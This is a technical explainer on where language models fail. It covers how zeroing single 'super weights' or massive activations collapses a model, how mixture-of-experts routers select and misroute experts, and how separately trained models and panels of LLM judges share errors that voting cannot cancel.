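A model that still works after losing several attention heads can fail when a single weight changes. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu, Wang and colleagues set one weight in Llama-7B to zero. The model's average score on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211, which means its typical probability for the correct token fell from about 18% to less than 0.1%. Setting 7,000 other very large weights to zero instead lowered the average score by less than one percentage point.

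This "super weight" is in an early MLP layer. It multiplies an already large number, producing an enormous entry in the residual stream that persists through the later layers. Without the super weight, the model shifts probability to common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with 81% probability. With the weight removed, its top prediction was "the", at 9%. Restoring the entry but not the weight recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also matter in other ways.

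Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already studied such unusually large entries in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of about 40,000 values in the stream for a short text were massive, and the largest was more than 10,000 times the median. Setting the massive values to zero lowered average accuracy from 69% to 37%, but setting them to their averages did no harm. Later layers therefore rely on them as constants that stay nearly the same whatever the text says.

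These layers attend mostly to the few tokens that carry the massive values. Removing the values therefore disturbs many heads at once, probably including heads that could have compensated. Redundant heads give little protection when they all depend on the same input.

Not every model is this fragile. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on a wider range of models and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text:

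| Massive activations | LLaMA-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 7.26 | 4.99 | 6.88 | 5.49 | 6.08 |
| Set to zero | 18,441 | 26 million | 172 | 5.52 | 6.23 |

Two models from the same family, Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, reacted very differently, and OLMo-2-7B had no massive activations. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would fail. But a language model can evidently work well without this weakness. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports better performance on several tasks after making the stream at the affected tokens less rigid.

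The evidence on super weights in newer models is less complete. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that setting the published super weights to zero sharply raised perplexity in each of five models. In OLMo-1B, removing two weights raised it from 13 to 47,951. Removing only the largest weights did not harm five other models, including Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-9B, but a super weight is not always among the largest, so those models may still have some.

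Larger parts can be single points of failure too. Some language models contain many sub-networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that removing a very small number of particular experts severely damages such models.

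## Selecting experts instead of averaging them

The neurons, heads and layers of an ordinary transformer all contribute to every token. A mixture-of-experts layer selects only a few of its components, called experts, for each token. Whether this makes the network more reliable depends on how much the experts differ and how often the layer selects the right ones.

### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

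A mixture-of-experts layer usually replaces an MLP layer. It contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that selects which of them to run. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, each of these layers has 128 experts and runs eight per token, so the model uses only 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion weights for each token.

*When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. The router multiplies the token's vector by a trained matrix to get one score per expert, then keeps the k experts with the highest scores. It turns those scores into positive weights that sum to one, using the same exponential formula as an attention head. The layer then runs the chosen experts and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its expert's weight.

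If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2, the first two run, and their outputs get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The other two don't run, so they contribute nothing to the result.

Every member of an ensemble is trained to answer alone and answers every input, usually with a fixed weight. Experts are trained only as parts of one network, and their weights change from token to token. Combining the chosen experts still does some averaging. If the two experts above made independent errors of equal size, their weighted sum would reduce the error variance by a factor of only 1.65, compared with 2 for an equal average. Some models also have shared experts, which run on every token. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two, and selects six more from 64 others for each token.

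### Two experts that are each good half the time

Suppose that two experts predict the daily temperature. In summer, expert A's predictions are 1 degree too high and expert B's are 9 degrees too high. In winter it is the other way round.

| | Error in summer | Error in winter | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A alone | 1 | 9 | 41 |
| Expert B alone | 9 | 1 | 41 |
| Average of A and B | 5 | 5 | 25 |
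| Correct routing | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Unequal weights would not improve the average, because both experts are equally accurate over the year. Giving A more weight reduces the squared error in summer but increases it by more in winter. Even if the two experts always erred in opposite directions, their average would be off by 4 degrees, a squared error of 16.

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts*, prove a general version. Call the errors of the right expert in the two halves ε₁ and ε₂, and those of the wrong expert δ₁ and δ₂. Each is the square root of what that half adds to the expert's average squared error. Correct routing has a squared error of ε₁² + ε₂². When δ₁δ₂ is larger than ε₁ε₂, no average with fixed weights can have a squared error below γ², where:

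γ = (δ₁δ₂ − ε₁ε₂) / (δ₁ + δ₂ + ε₁ + ε₂)

For the two temperature experts, γ² is 8. The true minimum is higher, but 8 is already eight times the error of correct routing.

### When selection beats averaging

Picking a single expert works best when each kind of input has one expert that is clearly better than the rest, and fails when the best prediction is a blend. If the temperature on a spring day is 10 degrees and the experts predict 8 and 12, either choice is wrong by 2 degrees but the average is exact. He, Yang and colleagues show that in such cases a router limited to one expert has an error that no amount of training data removes. Many current models run several experts per token, which allows for both situations.

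The router also has to learn which expert to use, and this adds an error of its own. For M experts, inputs of d numbers and n training examples, the theory limits the added error to a constant times:

M × (experts' remaining training error) + (Md/n) × log(Mdn)

The first term arises because the experts are still improving while the router learns to use them. The second comes from learning to route. Doubling the number of experts slightly more than doubles it, and doubling the data nearly halves it. Keeping only the top few experts adds a logarithmic term. This term grows if the router scores two experts by nearly the same criterion, because a small change in the router can then switch many inputs from one to the other. A larger pool of experts can divide the inputs more finely, but routing among them is harder.

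These are upper limits for an idealized procedure that tries a fine grid of possible routers and favours those that predict well. The theory does not cover ordinary training, which adjusts one router and all the experts together.

The usual router computes its scores with a linear map, so it divides the inputs along flat boundaries. If one expert is best inside a circle and another is best outside it, this router will give some inputs the wrong weights no matter how much data it has or how long it trains. This may matter less inside a language model, where earlier layers can arrange the tokens' vectors so that flat boundaries are enough.

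### Merging experts and deleting them

Deleting some of a model's experts is usually a better way to shrink it than merging several into their average, which would work if experts were noisy copies of one another. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) reports that deletion did better in most comparisons of the two approaches. Deleting a quarter of the experts in a Qwen3 model did little harm except when the model had to write text. Deleting half lowered scores by 22 percentage points on one writing task and 25 points on another, so many of the experts were doing something the others could not.

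*REAP the Experts* (2025) argues that merging does poorly because, once two experts become one, the router can no longer favour the first on some tokens and the second on others, and the merged model cannot recover that control. Merging may also do poorly because it averages the experts' weights, which in a nonlinear network is different from averaging their outputs. Its poor results therefore don't prove that averaging the outputs would work badly.

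### How balancing the load creates redundancy

Left alone, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the others learn little. Developers usually prevent this with a penalty during training:

balancing penalty = α × E × Σ fᵢPᵢ

E is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives that expert, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With 32 experts, the penalty is α when usage is perfectly even and 32α when the router sends every token to one expert with probability 1.

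Omi, Sen and Farhadi (2025), in *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers*, argue that penalizing a router for using experts unevenly makes the experts redundant. The penalty pushes the router to give experts nearly equal scores, so a slight change in a token's vector can send the token to a different expert. Similar tokens then train several experts, which learn the same things. This happens mostly early in training, when the vectors are changing fastest.

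Their alternative pushes the router's scoring vectors for different experts to be at right angles, so that similar tokens get similar scores. To measure redundancy, they ran every expert on the same tokens and averaged the cosine similarity between the outputs of each pair. They report the layer with the lowest value. Both models below have 32 experts per layer and run four:

| | Standard penalty | New penalty |
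|---|---|---|
| Similarity, 0.6 billion weights | 0.0255 | 0.0044 |
| Perplexity, 0.6 billion weights | 14.09 | 13.69 |
| Similarity, 3.1 billion weights | 0.0241 | 0.0028 |
| Perplexity, 3.1 billion weights | 8.52 | 8.30 |

With the new penalty, training also reached the standard penalty's final loss with about 36% fewer tokens. But less redundancy may not explain the gain, because both similarity values are tiny. A cosine of 0.0241 means an angle of 88.6 degrees, so even the more redundant experts had nearly unrelated outputs on average. Omi and colleagues also tried adjusting each expert's score up or down until usage evened out. This gave the smaller model a perplexity of 13.71, almost as good as with the new penalty. Much of the gain may therefore come from dropping the standard penalty rather than from making the experts more distinct.

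Redundant experts also protect less against errors than redundant neurons in a wide layer, because two copies can average out each other's errors only on tokens that both process.

### Adding experts until they stop helping

Developers normally guess the number of experts before training. Park and Park (2025), in *How Many Experts Are Enough?*, let the number grow during the first tenth of training. Their method, MASS, looks for an expert whose gradients have become unusually large and point in a direction unrelated to its current weights, which suggests that training is pushing it towards a second function. MASS copies that expert and penalizes the router for treating the two copies alike.

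MASS stops adding experts when it reaches a preset maximum or when new experts no longer help. Each time it adds an expert, it tests the previously added one by switching it off and measuring the loss. If the loss does not rise, MASS deletes that expert, and after enough failed tests it stops adding more. An expert can fail because others duplicate its work or because it has learned nothing useful, and the test does not distinguish between the two.

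On artificial text, MASS ended up with an average of 12.4 experts. Models with a fixed number of experts gained little beyond about 15. When Park and Park adapted BERT to five language tasks, the number of experts ranged from 9.5 to 12.7 depending on the task. On four image collections, MASS averaged 72.8% accuracy, the same as the best model with a fixed number of experts. Its main benefit is removing the need to search for a good number.

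### Specialists inside the experts

Researchers disagree about what experts specialize in. Some have found experts that favour subjects such as mathematics or medicine, while others have found that routing mostly depends on the individual word or its grammatical role. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that both sides studied too large a unit.

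Researchers scored every neuron inside the experts of six models by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, including the weight the router gave its expert. For each kind of text, they took the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer. Two samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, and samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%. Random sets would share about 6%.

These neurons cluster in some experts. For a typical subject, 13% to 23% of experts held more than their share of the neurons that mattered only to that subject, and together these experts held 66% to 83% of such neurons. The router also sent them more of that subject's tokens. But the same experts contained neurons for other subjects, which would explain why the tokens an expert receives often look like a mixture of subjects. Routing creates part of the pattern because the score includes the router's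 weight. When Zhou and colleagues corrected for how often each expert ran, the pattern persisted, but its link with routing was weaker.

Deleting parts of a model is a practical way to test whether the neuron or the expert is the unit that matters. With a quarter of the expert neurons deleted, the six models kept 91% to 98% of their performance. On GLM-4.7-Flash, the better of two methods for deleting neurons averaged 71.9 on 11 tasks, compared with 69.0 for deleting a quarter of the experts whole. On Qwen3 with half removed, deleting whole experts worked better, scoring 60.8 compared with 52.7 for deleting neurons. So the grouping of neurons into experts is meaningful, but an expert is not a single specialist, and choosing the right one only narrows down which neurons will be useful.

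### What a wrong choice costs

If the router in the temperature example picks the wrong expert on a fraction q of days, its average squared error is 1 + 80q. The plain average has an error of 25, so routing beats it only if the router is wrong on fewer than 30% of days. A router that chose at random would have an error of 41.

Yoon and colleagues looked for such mistakes in Qwen3-30B-A3B as it worked through hard mathematics problems that it had solved correctly. At each token, they replaced the eight experts chosen in the last layer with 32 other sets of eight, drawn from the router's higher-scoring candidates. They grouped tokens by the average probability that these other sets gave to the token in the correct solution:

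| | Above 90% | 50% to 90% | Up to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Router's set was the best of 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Probability with the router's set | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability with the best set | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |

On easy tokens the choice of experts hardly mattered, but on hard ones a better set than the router's was nearly always available. Three other models showed the same pattern. Some of the gap between the router's set and the best one is due to hindsight, since the best of 33 sets, picked with the answer known, will beat almost any choice made in advance. The router's choices on hard tokens were about average. Its set was among the best ten 37% of the time, compared with the 30% expected by chance.

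Training gives the router little chance to improve on this, because the loss depends only on the experts that ran and doesn't show whether another set would have done better. When Yoon and colleagues supplied that information and retrained only the last layer's router, two models solved slightly more competition problems within a given number of attempts. Some of the models' failures were therefore routing errors. But the gap on hard tokens stayed at about 20 percentage points, so most of it either required hindsight to close or was more than this router could fix.

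Averaging can recover part of what selection loses. In *MoEs Are Stronger than You Think*, Zibakhsh, Samragh and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the router's scores, ran the model several times per token and averaged the probabilities. With 32 runs, OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion weights, predicted text about as well as they estimate a version with 10.5 billion weights would. Each extra run helped less than the one before, and too much noise made the predictions worse. They report that running more experts at once does not work, because the model has not learned to combine so many.

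Another option is to average the routers. Veselý and Jitaru (2026), in *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?*, trained small networks with 2 to 32 experts and up to 32 routers on two image tasks and two numerical ones. Each router assigned a weight to every expert, and the network used the average of these weights. More routers reduced the loss on three of the four tasks, by up to about 10%, with little further gain beyond 16 routers. On the fourth task, reading house numbers, one router cut the loss by 20% compared with equal weights, but extra routers brought no consistent gain. Equal weights were worse than learned routing on every task.

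The gain came from diversity, as the routers led to more varied predictions while each stayed about as good as before. However, the experts became less accurate as routers were added, which offset part of the gain. Veselý and Jitaru did not measure running time, but they doubt that the improvement justifies the extra computation. Their networks were tiny and gave every expert some weight, so the results may not apply to language models that run only eight of 128 experts.

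In those models, correct routing keeps a specialist's output from being diluted. An equal average over 128 experts would give the only expert with the right answer less than 1% of the weight. But with routing, at most eight experts in the layer can offset one another's errors, and after a routing mistake, the experts that could have corrected it are not running. The ones that are running may be poor substitutes, because an expert learns only from the tokens it receives. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (2026) makes the related theoretical point that a mixture can predict accurately overall even if its experts are inaccurate on inputs that the router seldom sends them. Shared experts and later layers may still make up for a bad choice.

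## What separately trained models still get wrong together

Combining separately trained models should improve reliability more than combining the parts of one network. The parts share a training run and a loss function, and most of them take their input from a stream that other parts have written to. Separately trained models share none of these, though they may have learned from much of the same text. Whole models are also easier to study because they give complete answers, which researchers can mark right or wrong, unlike an attention head's output. Researchers can therefore measure how often two models fail on the same question and whether they give the same wrong answer.

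If separately trained models share most of their errors, the parts of a single network are unlikely to make independent errors. The comparison is inexact because parts that train together, unlike separately trained models, can learn to offset each other's errors.

### The error that disagreement reveals

Disagreement between language models reveals only part of their error. To measure how large that part is, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues started from the average cross-entropy loss of an ensemble's members. Some of this loss is irreducible, because no model could predict every next word with certainty. The rest is avoidable, and it splits exactly into two parts:

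members' avoidable loss = revealed error + hidden error

Revealed error is the members' average loss minus the ensemble's loss, which is the loss that combining the models removes. If the ensemble averages logits, revealed error equals the members' disagreement. Hidden error is the avoidable loss that the ensemble still has. Most of the ensembles had only two or three members, so the team adjusted the figures to estimate the revealed error of a very large ensemble.

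Both kinds of error shrink as models grow, roughly in proportion to the number of weights raised to a negative power. A larger exponent means a faster decline:

| Model family | Exponent for hidden error | Exponent for revealed error | Projected revealed share at a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.285 | 0.200 | 19% |
| DataDecide, trained on the C4 text collection | 0.240 | 0.162 | 17% |
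| DataDecide, trained on the Dolma text collection | 0.256 | 0.152 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 paired with Qwen3 | 0.276 | 0.118 | 33% |
| Delphi | 0.326 | 0.200 | 20% |
| The team's own small models | 0.170 | 0.082 | 13% |

As models grow, hidden error falls faster than revealed error in every family, so revealed error makes up a growing share of what is left. With the Pythia exponents, a model ten times as large has 48% less hidden error but only 37% less revealed error. If the revealed share starts at 10%, it is 12% after one tenfold increase in size and 17% after three. Larger models therefore disagree less than smaller ones, even though disagreement accounts for more of their remaining error. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues link the slow decline in disagreement to hard tokens, where it persists as models grow even though it soon fades on easy ones.

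In the projections, 67% to 87% of the avoidable error stays hidden even at a trillion weights. The projections extend the trends well beyond the models that the team measured, and they depend on the irreducible loss, which nobody knows. For the Qwen pairs, plausible values of that loss give a revealed share of 17% to 42%. If the loss were far below the team's estimates, the revealed share would shrink with model size instead of growing.

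Disagreement between the models is still a useful warning of error. The team estimated the models' error at individual points in a text by comparing their predictions with those of a stronger model. For the largest Qwen pair, disagreement explained 54% of the variation in this error, compared with 10% for one model's own uncertainty. Disagreement was also the better predictor for the largest models in the other public families, though by smaller margins, but it was worse for the team's own small models. The test cannot detect mistakes that the stronger model also makes.

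### Models that share part of their training

A cheap way to build an ensemble is to train one model part of the way, copy it, and train each copy separately from there. This is called late branching. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used it to find out how much disagreement survives when models share part of their training. They trained models with 0.8 million to 170 million weights, gave the copies the same remaining text in different orders, and compared each pair of branches with a pair that had trained separately from the start. The results fit a simple formula:

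share of disagreement lost ≈ 0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445

| Shared fraction of training | 0.5% | 2.5% | 12.5% | 62.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement lost, by the formula | 8% | 17% | 34% | 70% |

Models that branch halfway through training would lose about 63% of their disagreement. The formula is wrong for models that share all their training, because it gives a reduction of 86% when the models are identical and the reduction is actually 100%.

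The branches were as good individually as the independent models, but they shared more of their errors. In a model with 2.8 million weights that branched after 62.5% of its training, the individual models in both kinds of pair had an average loss of 1.542 bits per byte of text. Combining two independent models lowered the loss by 0.030, compared with 0.007 for two branches.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tried to restore the lost disagreement by rewarding one branch for differing from the other. Disagreement rose to between 2.3 and 2.7 times its previous level, but the members became less accurate, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the benefit. Leaving the copied weights unchanged and training only small add-on matrices also saves computation, but pairs of models made this way disagreed only a quarter to half as much as ordinary branches.

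The experiment does not prove that attention heads and neurons share almost all their errors, although extending the curve to components that share all their training would suggest it. Branches begin as copies of one partly trained model, whereas heads begin with different random weights and often develop different functions. Different starting weights alone produced most of the disagreement between independent models, and also changing the order of the data increased it by only about 4%. Unlike branches, heads also adjust to one another during training.

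The experiment shows that a shared history can make models fail together even after all contact between them ends. The exact figures may not carry over to large language models, since the experiment had only one independent pair for comparison at each size.

### Nine judges worth about two

Developers often use language models to grade other models' answers, and some use a panel of models in the hope that their errors will cancel. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as the right answer.

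The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the effective-number formula the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs. When Kohli simulated judges with the same error rates but independent errors, their majority vote was right about 94% of the time. The simulation allowed for some pairs being harder than others, as measured by how much people disagreed about them, but this difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the gap.

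All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time. If the judges' errors were independent, about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would be wrong. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, which were wrong 37% of the time.

Kohli then looked for better ways to combine the votes. One method estimated each judge's typical mistakes from the votes alone, and another gave more weight to judges that had been more accurate on other questions. Across four tasks, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. A third method, which chose weights using the correlations between judges' errors, closed 21% of the gap on one task but did worse than a plain vote on another. The best weights for correlated estimators can be hard to find because errors in the estimated correlations carry over into the weights.

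Rewording the instructions or reordering the options barely changed the correlation. When Kohli asked the judges to reason step by step, the correlation rose to 0.46 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

People's errors overlapped less than the models' did. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones on three tasks of this kind, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine judges. By the formula, these figures imply correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16 between people and 0.33 to 0.39 between models. But the comparison favours people, because their majority defined the right answer, so a mistake that most of them made would count as correct. Kohli also drew the ten labels at random from each question's pool instead of following the same ten people, so the estimate does not account for similarities between particular people that persist across questions.

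### Beating the average member or the best one

The benefit of Kohli's panel depends on whether it is compared with its average judge or its best one. The nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, and their vote improved on that by 4.5 percentage points. The best judge was right 71.8% of the time, only 0.2 points less than the vote. On three other tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. According to Kohli, an earlier study by Verga and colleagues favoured panels because it compared them with the average judge.

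Cancelling errors makes a panel better than its average member. The panel is better than its best member only if the cancellation reduces error by more than the gap between the best member and the average.

Comparing a panel with its best judge makes sense for a user who can identify that judge. Identifying it requires questions with known answers, and the best judge on one task may not be the best on the next. A Qwen model came first on Kohli's main task, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on two of the others. Without known answers, a user who picks one judge may get an average one or worse, and using a panel reduces that risk.

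A panel with a similar effective number did beat all its members. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used 21 judges at Amazon, made by giving seven models three different prompts each. The judges decided whether a product's description supported a stated fact about the product, such as its colour. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36, which makes them worth about 2.6 independent judges. The average judge was right on 88.0% of the 12,726 products, the best judge on 92.1% and the panel on 95.0%.

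The panel's score is probably too high. The process that generated the descriptions also gave each one a label. If the panel's vote matched that label, as it did for 88.9% of the products, the team accepted the label without further checks. An expert later reviewed 400 of these labels and overturned 12, all in cases where the judges had been split. At that rate, the panel's true accuracy would be about 93%. A second expert overturned only 5, which would put the panel's accuracy at about 94%. Corrected labels would also change the best judge's score, so the size of the panel's lead is uncertain.

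Even so, Amazon's panel clearly gained more over its average member than Kohli's did, despite a similar error correlation. A formula from Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, helps to explain the difference. In their model, each question gives every voter a score, part of which all the voters share, and a voter is wrong if its score falls below a threshold. With two possible answers and equally accurate voters, the error rate of even the best combining rule approaches this limit as the panel grows:

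limit = Φ(Φ⁻¹(e)/√r)

Here e is each voter's error rate and r is the correlation between the voters' scores. Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability using the bell curve, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse.

For Kohli's judges, e is 32.5% and the measured error correlation corresponds to an r of about 0.59. The limit is then about 28%, which matches the panel's actual error rate. For Amazon's judges, e is 12% and r is about 0.63, which gives a limit of about 7%. Voting would therefore remove about 15% of the errors for Kohli's judges and 42% for Amazon's. These calculations are rough, because both tasks had three possible answers and the judges differed in quality. But they show why an effective number alone isn't enough to predict how much a vote will help. When voters are usually right, few questions are hard enough that most voters get them wrong, even if their errors are correlated.

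### Why models make the same mistakes

At a given error correlation, more accurate models gain more from voting, but their errors also tend to be more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. For 349 models on a different set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

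The team then examined which pairs of models agreed most often when both were wrong. In the larger collection, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for models with the same basic design. Models of similar size also agreed more. More accurate models agreed more often even after the team accounted for these features. Among the 71 models, two that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 points more often, while sharing a company added only 2 points.

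These are associations, so they do not show why accurate models make the same mistakes. Good models may learn the same misconceptions from the same text. The questions they still miss may also tend to have one especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. If the key is wrong, models that agree on the right answer would be marked as sharing an error.

Using models from different companies is a weak safeguard against shared errors. Kohli found that pairs from the same company had an error correlation only 0.05 higher than other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the effective number fell from 2.18 to 1.93. Using different models is still better than giving one model different prompts. In Amazon's test, three models with one prompt each averaged 91.8% accuracy, compared with 89.9%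 for one model with three prompts.

Separately trained models also make similar errors when forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The three models' errors had a correlation of 0.77, which makes the models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people's errors. Possible causes include overlapping training text, similar methods of training on human feedback and the shared transformer design, but the study did not separate their effects.

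Some of the correlation between models' errors is unavoidable. Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If an event's true probability was 50%, two perfect forecasters would both say 50%, and their errors would be identical whether or not it happened.

Shared mistakes also distort the grades that models give one another, because a judge cannot catch an error it also makes. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Models less accurate than the judge usually scored higher than they should have, especially those from the judge's own company.

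### Right answers that lose the vote

A vote among models can be wrong even when at least one of them has the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option legal questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5% of them, while a vote among all 15 was right on 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

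The last figure is weaker evidence of knowledge than it looks, because if 15 models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of the questions. The number of models that were right on each question is more informative. All 15 were right on 95 questions, none on 5, and between one and three on 22. With random guessing, between one and three would be right on about 137 questions, and all 15 on almost none.

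The vote was wrong on 48 questions. These include the five that no model answered correctly and 22 that only one to three models answered correctly, possibly by luck. On the other 21, four to seven models chose the right answer but were outvoted. It is more plausible here that the models' answers contained enough information to find the right one and that voting failed to use it.

The right answer lost because models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Suppose that five of the 15 models are right. If the other ten split their votes evenly among the three wrong options, none of these gets more than four votes and the right answer wins. If nine of the ten choose the same wrong option, the right answer loses by nine votes to five.

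A vote only counts how many models chose each option, so five models that share a misconception carry as much weight as five that are well informed. Always following Gemini would have given 19 more right answers than the vote, but a user would need an answer key to know that. To reach 98.4%, the user would have to know which model to trust on each question, much as a mixture-of-experts router has to choose experts for each token.

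Some shared errors had causes that no combining rule could fix. Two of the ten hardest questions concerned a government resolution whose text the models did not have, and a third depended on a court ruling that was probably too recent to appear in their training data. Supplying the missing documents would probably help more than adding models. Another of the ten had inconsistent answer options.

### Choosing models by how they fail

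Combining rules can do little when models make the same errors, so Turkmen and colleagues changed which models vote. They prove that if errors are independent, the best group of a given size consists of the most accurate models. A less accurate model can help the group more than a more accurate one when errors are correlated, because it fails on different questions.

Turkmen and colleagues' method starts with the most informative single model, then repeatedly adds the model whose answers would provide the most information about the right answer beyond what the group's answers already provide. They tested it with 12 models on true-or-false versions of medical exam questions. Choosing by accuracy alone put four OpenAI models in the group before any other company's. In the same run, the new method's first five choices were two OpenAI models and one each from Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Google.

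The five models chosen by the new method had an average error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate. The best single model was wrong 16.9% of the time in one of the runs, so adding the next four most accurate models brought no clear benefit. The new method's gain was also small on general-knowledge questions, where its groups of six had an error rate of 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for groups of the six most accurate models.

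Turkmen and colleagues also tried a rule that penalizes a model for giving the same answers as the rest of the group, but it favored diversity too strongly and made the groups worse. On the medical questions, the second and third models it selected were right only 66% and 67% of the time, and the group's error rate levelled off at about 17.3%. The rule penalizes accurate models, which often agree because they are right. It also makes no use of shared errors, which can help if they are predictable. A combining rule that accounts for two models' tendency to fail together can adjust for it when they agree, much as a downstream neuron can subtract noise that its inputs share.

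To exploit such patterns, the combining rule needs many questions with known answers. The team's rule learned how often each possible pattern of votes went with "true" and how often with "false". Twelve models can produce 4,096 patterns, and the rule had only about 6,700 questions to learn from, so many patterns appeared rarely or never. Large groups did worse as a result. With all 13 models on the general-knowledge questions, the error rate was about 17%, compared with 15% for the best single model.

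Selection also works only if the available models fail in different ways. On a third task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the average correlation between the models' scores was 0.90, and selection helped only modestly.
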